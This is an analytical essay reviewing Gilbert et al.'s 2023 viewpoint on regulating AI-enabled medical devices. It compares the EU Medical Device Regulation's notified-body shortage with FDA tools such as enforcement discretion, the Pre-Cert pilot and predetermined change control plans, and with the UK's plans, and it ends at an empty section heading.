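# "Learning From Experience and Finding the Right Balance" (Gilbert et al., 2023)

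## The paper, its authors and the rules it discusses

*Learning From Experience and Finding the Right Balance*, by Gilbert, Anderson and colleagues, is about how governments should regulate medical products that use artificial intelligence (AI). Its six authors argue that these products need better-designed regulation, not simply more or less of it. They compare the European Union, where they think a strict new law on medical devices went badly; the United States, whose regulator they mostly admire; and the United Kingdom, which was writing its own rules after leaving the EU. The Journal of Medical Internet Research published the article on 14 April 2023 as a peer-reviewed viewpoint, meaning an argued opinion. The authors collected no new data. They base their argument on the literature they cite, their own experience and, to an extent that is hard to judge, two workshops.

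### How the paper came about

The workshops took place online on 25 January and 27 April 2022. The first dealt with the regulation of AI software as a medical device, and the second with how far countries should align their rules for it. A British research group on the governance of autonomous systems organised both, with money from UK Research and Innovation, the country's public research funder.

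Gilbert and colleagues list the participants as health care professionals and providers, regulators, bodies that digitise health systems, academics in law and regulatory science (research into how products should be tested, approved and monitored), regulatory specialists and consultants. They add "with consideration of the viewpoints of patient groups", which does not make clear whether any patient attended. Four of the six authors also wrote a companion article, Li, Williams and colleagues' *Regulating Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2023). Its shorter list leaves out patients but includes industry representatives, whom the first list does not name, along with regulators and academics.

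*Regulating AI/ML-enabled Medical Devices in the UK* (2023), a conference paper about the same two events, calls them "Chatham House workshops". Presumably they were held under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. That would explain why the viewpoint attributes no remark to anyone. But the authors also don't say how many people attended or which of their claims came out of the discussions, though the rule would have allowed both. A reader therefore can't count the workshops as evidence for any particular claim.

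The authors submitted the manuscript on 20 October 2022, under a title that ended in "A Perspective". The journal sent them the reviewers' comments on 11 January 2023, they returned a revised version six days later, and the journal accepted it on 21 February. They must have updated the text after submission, because the final version discusses EU proposals from December 2022 and January 2023. The EU did not adopt its general law on AI, the AI Act, until 2024, so the authors treat it throughout as a proposal.

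### The authors and their declared interests

Stephen Gilbert, the lead author, is professor of medical device regulatory science at the Technical University of Dresden. He trained in computational biology and physiology, according to TU Dresden's *Stephen Gilbert becomes a second member of the faculty* (2026), and before Dresden he was a director at Ada Health, a medical AI company in Berlin, where he was responsible for clinical trials and regulatory evaluation. Stuart Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Edinburgh, works on dependable systems, meaning systems whose failure would have unacceptable consequences. Robin Williams, also at Edinburgh, is a social scientist who studies technology. Phoebe Li is professor in law and technology at the University of Sussex. Martin Daumer, of the Technical University of Munich, studied physics and earned a doctorate in mathematics. Tom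 Melvin, a medical doctor, taught medical device regulation at Trinity College Dublin when the paper appeared.

Three of the six authors declared interests. Gilbert advises Ada Health and holds share options in it, and he has consulted for four other companies: Una Health, Lindus Health, FLO and Thymia. Daumer is managing director of Trium Analysis Online, which he co-founded in 2000. TUM's *Prof. Dr. Martin Daumer* also connects him with CTG Online, a medical device for monitoring maternity wards. Melvin sits unpaid on Pumpinheart's advisory board. He also declared his past work as a senior medical officer at the Irish device regulator and as co-chair of a European Commission working group on clinical evidence for devices. He held the first role for seven years and the second for five, according to EMWA's *Tom Melvin*, a conference biography.

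### What counts as a medical device, and what to call it

Whether the law treats a health app as a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it for. *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, a report by the British device regulator, the MHRA, on a meeting in February 2026, sets out the British test. A product is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating a disease. The label, instructions and advertising show what the manufacturer intends. An app that only files photographs of moles by date would probably not be a medical device, but it would become one if its maker promised that it checks the moles for melanoma, even with the same camera and much of the same code.

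The boundary is less tidy than this makes it sound. Participants in that meeting, which dealt only with products built on large language models, pointed out that advice to walk 10,000 steps a day is ordinarily lifestyle advice, but that it looks more like medical advice when the recipient is on obesity medication. They also doubted that a maker should escape regulation with a disclaimer. In their view, software that tells a user "You have this disease" probably is a device, whatever the small print says. (The report records the participants' opinions, and the regulator does not present it as policy.)

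Gilbert and colleagues use "AI-enabled medical device" (AIeMD) for a product with a medical purpose that uses AI for some or all of its function. The term could cover a scanner that contains AI, but the paper deals mainly with standalone software such as the skin app. "Digital health technology" is a broader term that covers software and connected tools for health, whether or not they are legally medical devices.

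Two other names were already in use, and the authors rejected both. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which national regulators coordinate, used "AIMD" for artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices. The authors liked the full term but not the abbreviation, because it already stood for active implantable medical devices, such as pacemakers, in EU law. The British regulator used "AI as a medical device", or AIaMD. The authors objected that this phrase leaves unclear whether AI performs the device's main function or only a small part of it.

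These are sensible reasons, but the new name has not replaced the others. The forum's own working group is called "AI/ML" in Diamond and Pearson (2025), *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-Enabled Devices*. The British regulator still used "AIaMD" in 2026, and EU guidance uses another term, "medical device artificial intelligence", according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. A literature search on the subject needs to include all of these terms.

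### Risk classes

Once a product counts as a device, its risk class determines how much evidence the maker must produce and whether an outsider has to check it. The EU and the UK both use four classes, which are I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest risk to highest. The main law the paper discusses is the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 (MDR), and its Rule 11 covers software. According to Osborne Clarke's summary, software that influences diagnosis or therapy generally belongs in class IIa, and moves up to IIb or III if a wrong output could do more serious damage.

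Any harm from the skin app would be indirect. The app can tell a person with melanoma that the mole is harmless, and that person may then see a doctor months too late. Li and colleagues complain that the MDR's classification focuses on physical harm to individuals and so largely neglects harms visible only across a population, such as an app missing more cancers in one ethnic group than in another.

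Real products show how much the class can vary. SkinVision, a phone app for checking one's own skin, was in class I under the older EU directive, according to *Regulatory information* from NICE, the body that assesses treatments and technologies for the health service in England. SkinVision (2025) announced a class IIa certificate under the MDR in August 2025. DermaSensor, a handheld instrument for health professionals, received a class IIb CE mark in June 2026, according to HospiMedica's *Handheld AI Device for Point-of-Care Skin Lesion Assessment Receives CE Mark* (2026). DERM, which makes clinical decisions about lesions autonomously, is in class III in the EU, according to Skin Analytics' *Regulatory Certification*. In the UK, the same product line obtained class IIa in 2022.

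It makes sense that software that decides on its own ranks highest. It is less clear why a tool for trained professionals should rank above an app for the general public. The two makers' exact claims may explain the difference, or different assessors may have interpreted the rule differently. Li and colleagues describe such inconsistency as a potential weakness of the European system.

### Who approves devices

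In the EU, manufacturers of medical devices above the lowest risk class hire a notified body instead of applying to a central agency for approval. Notified bodies are independent organisations, designated by national authorities, that carry out or supervise the conformity assessment, the check that a device meets the legal requirements. If the device passes, the manufacturer may put the CE mark on it and sell it throughout the EU. Makers of most devices in the lowest risk class, class I, can declare compliance themselves without a notified body.

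The difference between class I and class IIa therefore matters a great deal to a software company. SkinVision moved from class I, where a maker can usually declare its own product compliant, to class IIa, where it has to find a notified body, sign a contract and wait. Li and colleagues report that developers without such a contract could wait a long time even for an answer to a regulatory question.

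In the United States, a single federal regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reviews devices itself. It sorts them into three classes, whose numbers do not correspond to the European ones. Class III devices carry the highest risk and normally require the most demanding review. For many class II devices, the maker files a premarket notification showing that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

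In a final order effective from 24 April 2026, the FDA moved certain software-aided devices for examining skin lesions from class III to class II and attached special controls, which are extra requirements for that type of device. The order covers devices that physicians trained in skin cancer use as an aid to diagnosis, so a company with an app for the general public could not simply rely on it.

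The British system derives from the European one and resembles it. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) is the regulator, and independent "approved bodies" do the work that notified bodies do in the EU, leading to a UKCA mark instead of a CE mark. When Li and colleagues wrote in 2023, the law in Great Britain still contained the provisions of three older EU directives, while Northern Ireland followed current EU law. A company that wanted to sell a skin app in both London and Belfast had to consider two sets of rules.

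### Software that changes after approval

All three systems developed around physical products. In an interview with HealthManagement (2023), Gilbert said that much existing regulation arose mainly around implants, without AI or even modern software development in mind. A hip implant is finished when it leaves the factory, so it makes sense to examine the design thoroughly once and then watch for problems. Li and colleagues identify the underlying assumption that a product will stay more or less the same after approval, or at least change slowly.

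Software changes over time, and AI software has a particular reason to change. Developers build it by training, in which a program adjusts its internal settings to fit a large set of examples. Lopsided examples produce skewed results. Li and colleagues mention a melanoma detection tool that failed on black skin because its developers had trained it on images of white patients.

Suppose the maker of the skin app discovers the same fault a year after approval. The obvious remedy is to retrain the app with more images of dark skin. But retraining can change how the app behaves on all skin, including the light skin where it used to do well, and the test results the maker submitted describe the old version. If the change counts as significant, the maker may face the cost and delay of a new assessment. It can keep its paperwork valid by leaving the fault in place. This perverse incentive most affects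 small companies, which Li and colleagues describe as already struggling with the time and cost of compliance.

It is also not always clear which changes require a new assessment. According to the MHRA report, a company can handle some updates through its ordinary quality management, but a broader diagnostic claim or greater autonomy may change the device's intended purpose and so trigger reclassification and a new assessment. Retraining is hard to place in either category because the app's purpose stays the same but its answers may differ.

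An app can also get worse without an update. Its accuracy depends on how closely the patients and pictures it is used on resemble those it was trained on, so a new phone camera or a different group of users could make it less accurate. A check before sale cannot catch this, so it has to be found through post-market surveillance, which is the collection and review of safety and performance data once the device is in use.

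Li and colleagues point out that approved devices with trained models run them in a fixed form, and that existing regulation is one reason why diagnostic AI does not learn continuously in use. The everyday difficulty in 2023 was that developers wanted to release deliberate improvements more often than the approval system could comfortably handle. One remedy that Gilbert and colleagues favour is a plan, approved in advance, that sets out which changes a maker may make and how it must test each one. Without something like this, the maker has to return to its assessor for every significant update, and assessors were already in short supply in the EU.

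## The argument for better regulation, tested on Europe's device law

The EU's shortage of assessors is the main example in Gilbert and colleagues' case against badly designed regulation. The case has four premises. Excessive or badly run regulation keeps useful products from patients. Regulation that is too weak lets careless manufacturers harm them. Each failure creates public pressure in the opposite direction, so policy swings between too strict and too lax. Finally, regulators with enough resources and evidence can stop the swing and promote both safety and innovation.

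Two conceptual diagrams, neither based on measurements, illustrate this. One, captioned "Societal level feedback loops in regulation", shows regulation swinging as harm to patients brings calls for tighter rules and product shortages bring calls for looser ones. The other shows the goals a regulator has to balance: keeping patients safe, letting new companies enter the market, and encouraging new thinking at established ones.

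"Better regulation" is an EU and UK policy under which officials estimate a law's effects before adopting it and later check whether they occurred. It differs from deregulation, which removes requirements, and from a precautionary approach, which restricts a product until regulators know enough about its risks. For the skin app, deregulation might mean letting the maker vouch for its own app. Precaution might mean keeping the app off the market until long studies show that it doesn't delay cancer diagnoses. Under better regulation, officials would first ask what evidence would reveal missed melanomas, how much that evidence would cost, and whether enough people are available to check it. The resulting rule could be stricter than the present one.

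Gilbert and colleagues oppose careless deregulation because it could endanger patients and because manufacturers have more work to do if British rules diverge from European ones. They accept precaution only "in limited circumstances, where there are no alternatives".

Their evidence for the premises is uneven. To show that scarcity creates public pressure, they cite two articles on the American shortage of infant formula, one of them a New York Post piece blaming the FDA. Formula is not a medical device, and the regulator in that story is the one they otherwise hold up as a model. For the claim that the MDR made products unavailable and stifled innovation, they cite seven sources. Four are press reports and one is an assessment by German manufacturers. The others are a position paper from the EU's coordination group of national authorities and a 2019 article in a journal of the US International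 Trade Commission. None of the seven titles mentions software or AI. The authors themselves call it anecdotal that companies now seek American approval first, and the source they cite for it is the 2019 article, which appeared two years before the MDR applied. (Companies may of course have changed their plans in anticipation.)

Safety and innovation can plausibly advance together where a rule wastes effort. If a manufacturer has to enter the same device in several national databases because the European one isn't finished, ending the duplication saves money without reducing safety. But removing waste doesn't settle every conflict between the two goals. A longer clinical study may catch a dangerous fault, but it also delays patients' access to a useful device. Better regulation can't remove that trade-off, though it can make sure the delay has some benefit.

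### From implant scandals to a shortage of assessors

The EU adopted the MDR after the previous system failed to protect patients from unsafe devices. For several years, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade silicone its notified body had approved. According to EU Monitor, about 40,000 women in the United Kingdom, 30,000 in France and 18,500 in Spain received PIP implants. Some metal hip joints and surgical meshes also proved unsafe.

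These cases support the premise about weak regulation, although the PIP case also involved deception, and breast implants had been in the highest risk class since 2003. Notified bodies could already inspect factories unannounced. They differed greatly in how they used this power, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment on the Revision of the Regulatory Framework for Medical Devices* (2012).

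The history fits the premise about swings less well. The Commission, which drafts EU laws, first consulted the public on new device rules in 2008. Its draft impact assessment of August 2011 already proposed closer scrutiny of certain devices, some months before the PIP findings became widely known. The scandal did add pressure, and in June 2012 the European Parliament asked for a shift towards official authorisation before sale for some devices, including at least classes IIb and III. But the Commission kept the notified bodies and proposed to supervise them more closely.

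The EU adopted the MDR in 2017, and it applied from May 2021 after a one-year postponement during the pandemic. Notified bodies had to qualify again under stricter requirements. There had been 78 under the older directives in 2011. In its *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, puts the number designated at 18 in 2020, 25 in 2021, 36 in 2022 and 42 in 2023. The Commission had expected the new European database, EUDAMED, to be fully operational and mandatory between 2022 and 2024, but its first four modules became mandatory only in May 2026.

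In March 2023 the EU gave manufacturers of older devices more time, until the end of 2027 for high-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the rest, subject to conditions. The European Commission attributed the extension to notified bodies' limited capacity and manufacturers' insufficient preparation. The extension was already law when Gilbert and colleagues' paper appeared that April, though the paper still describes it as a proposal. They point out that it did not directly help new devices, which had no old certificate to extend. A start-up with a new skin app could benefit only indirectly, if makers of older products needed assessors less urgently.

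The backlog lasted well beyond the extension. Between February 2021 and October 2024, manufacturers filed 28,069 applications under the MDR and notified bodies issued 10,554 certificates, according to the European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025). Some of the gap reflects normal assessment time, since assessing a quality system together with a product usually takes 13 to 24 months and some applications were recent. The Commission calls the number of certificates comparable to that under the old directives, but its own footnote gives the older figure as 25,034.

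Gilbert and colleagues suggest several ways in which legislators could have prevented this. They could have made the IT systems optional until they worked, and given organisations stronger incentives to become notified bodies. They could also have phased in the new duties of notified bodies, the types of device covered and the requirements on manufacturers, instead of needing everything to be ready at once. The later rescue measures were similar. The 2023 law staggered the deadlines by risk class, and the Commission has introduced EUDAMED module by module. These measures show that legislators found phasing practicable, though not that it would have worked earlier.

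### Four checks on the regulators

Gilbert and colleagues ask who regulates the regulator. They want legislators to treat a new regulation the way device law requires manufacturers to treat a device, which means assessing its risks, submitting it to an outside check, monitoring it in use, and finding and correcting the cause of any failure. They describe these checks only briefly, so what follows applies them to the shortage of notified bodies.

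**Impact assessment.** Before proposing the law, officials would have compared the number of certificates manufacturers would need with the number notified bodies could issue. Even a rough calculation shows an alarming workload. The 25,034 certificates under the old directives come to about 320 per body if spread over 78 bodies, and about 700 if spread over the 36 designated in 2022. Officials in 2012 could not have known the later certificate count or how many bodies would qualify, but they could have tried a few estimates.

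They could have done the same for time. Designation under the MDR has taken 1,041 days on average. At that pace, a body that applied when the law entered into force in May 2017 would have been designated around the end of March 2020, about two months before the original start date.

Independent scrutiny would have meant that a board outside the regulatory system judged the draft law against stated performance requirements. These might have required a set number of notified bodies to be ready before the law applied, and a decision on every complete application within a certain time. The board could have objected before the law was adopted in 2017 and, if it also had the power to postpone the start, again in 2020, when 18 bodies had qualified.

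Gilbert et al. name no specific requirements and concede that setting them would be difficult, because so much depends on outside political, legal and economic conditions. They also admit that the board would add complexity and that choosing its members would be hard.

If performance had been monitored from 2017 on, officials would have tracked pending designations, applications, certificates and waiting times. This would probably have alerted them to the delays by 2019, as designation applications went undecided for long periods. The series of surveys that the Commission uses to track applications and certificates begins only in February 2021, three months before the law applied. Monitoring has since become routine, and all 53 bodies designated under the MDR or its sister law on laboratory tests answered the nineteenth survey by the Austrian National Public Health Institute (2026) and its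 partners.

Notified bodies differ so much in output that counting them would not be enough. Of 41 Team-NB members, two had each issued more than 1,000 certificates under the new laws by the end of 2025, while 33 had each issued fewer than 300.

Once the queue had formed, investigators doing a root-cause analysis would have measured where the time went. The European Commission eventually did this in its evaluation and found that the two slowest steps in designating notified bodies were on-site checks of a body's plan for correcting faults, with a median of 245 days, and the wait for the national authority's decision after the joint European team had given its opinion, with a median of 197 days. The notified body and its national authority were responsible for both steps, not the European team. An analysis in 2021 or 2022 could not have prevented the shortage, but it might have directed help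 to the national authorities sooner. It would also have cast some doubt on the paper's proposal to increase incentives for notified bodies, since a body that has already applied needs a faster decision more than a stronger incentive to apply.

Monitoring seems the most useful of these checks here because it requires no forecast. But legislators may already have had enough information. Gilbert and colleagues cite early worries about readiness and say that legislators acted only after several years of calls from stakeholders. Another warning helps little if nobody has to act on it. The paper's proposal to keep IT systems optional until they work is stronger in this respect, because the law would determine what happens when a system is late.

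### The impact assessment that already existed

Two near-duplicate paragraphs in the paper differ in how much they claim better regulation could have achieved. In one, the paper's principles "may have prevented or at least warned of" the capacity problem, while in the other they might well have prevented many aspects of the failure, with the requirement for an impact assessment being particularly important. According to the paper, such an assessment would have been "immensely challenging" because it had to predict how many independent organisations would choose to go through an arduous approval process.

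The European Commission published an impact assessment with its MDR proposal in September 2012, though a reader could easily conclude that there never was one. The assessment discussed notified bodies at length. The Commission estimated that inspecting one body would take about 36 working days of assessors' time, and that the extra paperwork for notified bodies would cost under €100,000 a year in total. It also predicted that stricter requirements would reduce the number of bodies.

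But when the Commission compared the options for notified bodies, it did not estimate how many certificates the remaining bodies could issue. It treated the expected fall in their number as a reason fewer inspectors might be needed later. It expected no noteworthy economic effect on bodies that already followed good professional standards, and thought that joint inspections by European and national experts could probably begin relatively quickly. The officials' figure of 36 working days covered only the labour of inspection, so it wasn't necessarily wrong, but they overlooked the waiting included in the eventual 1,041 calendar days.

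The Commission's Impact Assessment Board, an internal body, also gave the draft a form of independent scrutiny. It received the draft on 23 August 2011 and gave a favourable opinion a month later. It asked for better explanations on several points, including the case for checking some assessments before certification. The Commission's list of the board's recommendations does not include notified-body capacity.

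Officials assessed the proposal and a board reviewed it, but the capacity problem remained. This weakens the stronger version of Gilbert and colleagues' counterfactual, that applying the principles of better regulation would have been enough to catch the problem. The weaker version still stands, because they say the principles had to be applied *well*, and a good assessment would have asked about capacity, though the need to ask is easier to see after the shortage. The law adopted in 2017 also differed significantly from the 2012 proposal, so even an excellent assessment would have needed updating before the final vote.

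### What the Commission found in 2025

EU law required the European Commission to evaluate the MDR by May 2027. The Commission began early, in 2024, and published the results in December 2025. Its *Executive Summary of the Evaluation* (2025) reports stronger safety requirements and oversight, but also disproportionate compliance costs, delays and reduced availability of devices. These findings are close to what Gilbert and colleagues had argued, though the details support some of their claims better than others.

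More notified bodies would probably solve only part of the problem, because most of the cost of certification seems to arise inside the company, from documentation, clinical data and staff time. Companies reported an average total cost of €641,878 for their first certificate covering a manufacturer's full quality system, and €882,988 for their most recent one. The notified bodies' fees averaged only €43,417 and €48,968. The averages for total cost are rough because they come from just 25 and 56 companies. The European Commission also concludes that small companies bear a disproportionate share of the cost, although its data did not allow a proper comparison with large ones.

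The queue has eased, and stakeholders no longer regard notified-body capacity as a main problem for medical devices, though they still complain about unpredictable procedures and differing interpretations. Notified bodies were not solely to blame for delays, since certification time divides almost evenly between them and manufacturers. In one survey, 71.2% of notified bodies said that more than half of the clinical or performance evaluation reports they received were incomplete or inaccurate. Gilbert and colleagues' claim that innovative developers faced their difficulties "generally through no fault of their own" may hold for some AI companies, but it describes applicants as a whole poorly.

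The evidence on how the MDR has affected innovation is still mostly opinion. In the public consultation, 86.6% of respondents disagreed that the MDR had contributed to innovation, but the Commission acknowledges that people with complaints are more likely to respond. The European market grew by about 6% a year over the past decade, and the number of medical device patents granted rose by 29.5% between 2017 and 2024. Neither figure settles whether the MDR has hindered innovation, because demand can grow even while companies launch new products elsewhere first.

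The effect on availability is similarly uncertain. Almost 60% of health professionals reported shortages in the previous three years, and only 52% of manufacturers surveyed in 2024 intended to transfer their orphan devices, which serve small groups of patients, to the new system. According to the evaluation, however, nobody can credibly estimate how much the regulations alone have affected availability. The summary refers to "reduced device availability" without this caveat.

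The evidence on safety is no stronger. The Commission knows of no major safety crisis since the regulations were introduced, but most devices in use had entered the market under the old rules. Reports of serious incidents rose by more than 20% between 2022 and 2024, while corrective actions in the field rose by about 1%. MedTech Europe (2026), the industry association, takes this as a sign that more reporting does not automatically make products safer. It could equally mean that authorities now hear about problems they used to miss. There is no reliable baseline from before the MDR, so the figures can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

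### The case for strictness, and the reform

The best defence of the MDR starts with the record of the old directives. European patients could get some complex devices several years before American patients, but the evidence was sometimes insufficient and some devices were later withdrawn. A delayed device can still arrive next year, whereas a patient with a faulty implant may need another operation, and someone whom an app has falsely reassured about a melanoma may be treated too late. The benefits of strict rules are also harder to see than the costs, because a company knows what it spent on a clinical study but nobody can identify the patients the study protected.

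On this view, the law was partly meant to reduce the number of notified bodies. The 2012 assessment describes a body that lost its designation for a type of catheter because it could not show that it was competent to assess such devices. Most of the faults inspectors later found during MDR designation concerned processes and resources, which a body needs to do its job properly. Keeping bodies that can't meet such requirements out of the market gives patients some protection.

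This is a good defence of the MDR's standards, but not of its timetable. Patients gain nothing when a competent body waits months for a decision or a sound device sits in a queue. Gilbert and colleagues have the better argument on the timetable, and it doesn't depend on their weaker evidence about innovation. But to make it, they need to distinguish more carefully between a requirement that is too demanding and one that took effect before anyone could carry it out.

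On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the law. According to Amand-Eeckhout (2026), in a briefing on the proposal, it aims at faster access to safe and innovative devices while keeping patient safety the highest priority. A summary by the European Parliament describes targeted amendments and identifies inefficient coordination, inconsistent application of the rules and costly procedures as the faults to correct. The proposal would also change the European Medicines Agency's support for the panels of experts who advise on devices. (Its provisions on AI belong to the dispute over the AI Act.)

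MedTech Europe, which has a stake in the rules, maintains that Europe's system would remain stringent even with every simplification in place. Team-NB (2026), whose members earn fees from assessments, coordinated a response that includes a call to keep preventive safeguards throughout a device's life.

The proposal looks like the easing of rules that Gilbert et al. (2023) predicted would follow scandal and strict regulation. It may also be a correction based on experience, which they recommend. One way to tell is to see whether the Commission applied their checks to its own reform. It did evaluate the existing law first, but its Regulatory Scrutiny Board did not select that evaluation for review. The three staff documents accompanying the proposal are the evaluation, its summary and *Cost-savings* (European Commission, 2025), none of which is an impact assessment.

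## The flexible tools it takes from American and British regulators

Gilbert and colleagues look mainly to the United States for examples of regulators who try out their rules before imposing them. The US can apply a new rule without waiting for dozens of independent bodies to qualify, and the FDA does its own regulatory science, with four associated centres at American universities. The FDA usually publishes a discussion paper, then draft guidance, then final guidance, and it generally has its IT systems running before a law depends on them. Europe lacked most of this when the MDR took effect.

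### Enforcement discretion

Enforcement discretion is a regulator's stated choice not to enforce certain legal requirements on a class of lower-risk products, which remain medical devices in law. Since 2013 the FDA has applied it to many health apps and similar tools, which in effect frees their makers from registration and review.

Gilbert and colleagues like this because reviewers can spend their time on riskier products while the makers of simple apps get on with developing them. The FDA also needed no new legislation to do it. But they acknowledge that the practice has been controversial and that the guidance introducing it did not detail how closely the FDA watches these products or how the policy might change. They therefore advise makers to work near the standard of an approved device anyway and to close any remaining gap as quickly as possible.

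A maker who follows that advice loses part of the saving, and the FDA may never find out about one who ignores it. Companies that don't have to register their apps are hard to count, as are the patients those apps have misled. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's own principle that officials should monitor how a regulation performs.

In Britain, a related problem is that makers themselves declare many AI products to be class I. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an advisory body that the MHRA set up in 2025, concluded that this leaves the risks and benefits to patients poorly understood, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. The commission thought some of these products might need more oversight before use.

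In January 2026 the FDA extended its discretion by revising its guidance on clinical decision support software, which helps health professionals choose a diagnosis or treatment. It said it did not intend to enforce device requirements on some software that gives a clinician a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the clinician can check the basis for the recommendation.

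### The Pre-Cert pilot

A regulatory sandbox is a temporary, supervised trial in which developers and a regulator test a new way of regulating. Sandboxes are hard to run in the EU because notified bodies don't make policy. Gilbert and colleagues count the FDA's Pre-Cert pilot as a sandbox. In September 2017 the agency chose nine companies for it: Apple, Samsung, Verily, Pear Therapeutics, Tidepool, Phosphorus, Roche, Johnson & Johnson and Fitbit. The FDA focused on each company's "culture of quality", hoping that companies with sound habits could get their software to market faster.

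Under this approach, the maker of the skin app might have shown how its developers test new versions, trace faults and handle complaints, and received a shorter review of the app in return. The idea suits software, which changes too often for a reviewer to inspect every version. But a careful company can still train a classifier on the wrong photographs, so good record-keeping doesn't show whether the app finds melanomas.

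The pilot also ran into practical problems, which the FDA described in a 2022 report. The agency lacked the legal power to enforce the new approach or to make companies disclose the information it needed. The nine companies in the pilot supplied few devices. The FDA had to restrict enrolment further because rivals outside the pilot could have claimed substantial equivalence to a device that entered the market through it.

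The FDA concluded that rapidly changing technologies could benefit from a new system, which would need new legislation. The pilot ended with that conclusion, and Pre-Cert did not become a regular route to market.

Gilbert and colleagues complain that the selection leaned towards large corporations, when small and medium-sized companies produce many of the innovations. The list does lean that way, but some of that bias may come from the method, since a start-up with its first product has little history to assess.

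### Predetermined change control plans

The American idea with the most lasting effect is the predetermined change control plan, which sets out changes to a device in advance. The version Gilbert and colleagues describe has two parts. A "prespecification" lists the changes the maker may make, and an "algorithm change protocol" describes how the maker must carry out and test them.

Here is an invented example. The plan for a skin app permits its maker to retrain the lesion classifier on new photographs, but not to change what the app is for. After each retraining, the maker has to test the app on photographs of 500 confirmed melanomas that the developers did not use in training. The test measures sensitivity, the share of cancers that the app finds. Because 500 cases are only a sample, the plan applies its limit to the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for the luck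 of the draw. That lower bound must be at least 90%. With *p* as the measured sensitivity and *n* as the number of cancers, a common approximation is:

lower bound = *p* − 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If the retrained app finds 470 of the 500 cancers, its sensitivity is 94% and the lower bound is about 91.9%, so it passes and the maker may release it. If it finds 455, its sensitivity is 91%, but the lower bound is about 88.5%, so it fails. It needs to find at least 462 to pass.

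As written, this plan has several flaws. An app that calls every mole cancerous would find all 500 melanomas and pass, so the maker would also need a limit on false alarms. The overall score could also hide the fault that the retraining was supposed to fix. If 25 of the 500 melanomas are on dark skin, the app could find only 10 of those and still reach 470 by finding 460 of the other 475. A separate limit for dark skin would need more than 25 cases, because even 24 correct answers out of 25 would give a lower bound of only about 88%.

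Repeated testing creates a subtler problem by making a lucky pass more likely. A version whose true sensitivity is exactly 90% has roughly a 4% chance of passing by luck. If the maker tests twenty such versions and releases whichever one passes, the chance that at least one passes could be more than half.

Better drafting can deal with all of these, but no such plan can catch a problem that nobody foresaw or one that appears only in use. For example, a new phone camera can make an app less accurate, but because the maker hasn't changed the app, it never runs the test in the protocol.

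Congress wrote these plans into American law in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section lets the FDA approve a plan along with the device, and the maker can then make the changes the plan covers without a new application. Gilbert and colleagues' paper appeared almost four months after Congress acted but still describes the plan as something "envisioned". In December 2024 the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled software, asking makers to describe the planned changes, explain how they will develop, test and release them, and assess the benefits and risks.

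### The American safety record

Gilbert and colleagues admire the FDA for its procedures. They conclude, explicitly as opinion, that the United States is less prone to regulatory failure caused by a lack of resources or unfinished IT systems. They do not compare patient outcomes. They cite a 2012 review by Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim of how device regulation performs in the United States and the EU, but only for points about the systems' flexibility or transparency. Much of their account of the FDA relies on a single 2021 article by Lievevrouw, Marelli and Van Hoyweghen.

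Some later evidence on outcomes is somewhat unfavourable. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a research letter in JAMA Health Forum in August 2025, Lee and colleagues examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 and linked 60 of them, about 6%, to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and many of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation. The usual American route helps explain this, because a maker can often show substantial equivalence without a clinical study.

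Recalls are a rough measure of harm. Some amount to a software correction, and a regulator that looks harder will find more faults. The American figures are also hard to compare with European ones, because the EU's device database became mandatory only in 2026, and only in part. Still, so many recalls in the first year suggest that better testing before sale would have caught some of the faults. Lee and colleagues counted only authorised devices, so their figures leave out the apps that reached patients under enforcement discretion.

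Gilbert et al.'s confidence in the FDA's resources has held up less well. In February 2025 the US government dismissed some of the agency's device staff, and the FDA soon called a number of them back. In March the health department announced it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs, though it said the cuts would not affect device reviewers. A central regulator can avoid a shortage like Europe's, but it depends on one government's budget and intentions, whereas no single government could cut back the EU's notified bodies so quickly.

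### Change plans for all British device software

Britain was still choosing its approach when the paper appeared. Gilbert and colleagues thought it could follow the EU closely, follow the FDA, or go its own way, which would have drawbacks. The government had consulted on new device rules in late 2021 and published its response in June 2022. They were most impressed by the response's proposal to allow predetermined change control plans for all medical device software, whether or not it uses AI, which they call "revolutionary and highly interesting".

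Under the proposal, a plan could cover both ordinary updates and retraining, including some changes that would otherwise count as significant. Plans would be voluntary at first, and the MHRA would combine them with surveillance strong enough to detect faults quickly.

A change control plan has to describe changes beforehand, but many software teams work in an "agile" way, releasing small changes often and deciding on the next one after seeing how users respond. Gilbert and colleagues don't discuss this difficulty. The maker of a classifier can set a numerical test for every future retraining, but it is much harder to write a test for a feature that nobody has thought of yet. Plans for general software would probably have to cover types of change, and those types could become so broad that the regulator would be approving very little in particular.

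The government planned to introduce its new device law in 2023. Stricter rules on post-market surveillance took effect in Great Britain in June 2025, but work on change plans has been slower. The UK government's *RHC report on the regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (2025) shows that ministers were still replying to an advisory council's recommendations in March 2025. A year later, an MHRA representative briefed the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare on manufacturers' experience with the plans, according to the commission's *Summary minutes* (2026). Commissioners wanted to know what performance data regulators would see and whether one plan could cover a whole category of technology. They also agreed on the need to consider how to build post-market surveillance into the plans. Building it in would help with the new phone camera, because someone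 would be checking the app's results even when its maker had changed nothing.

In October 2026 the government promised draft guidance by December on managing changes to AI-enabled devices. The guidance as announced is narrower than the 2022 proposal, which covered all device software.

### The airlock rule and the AI Airlock

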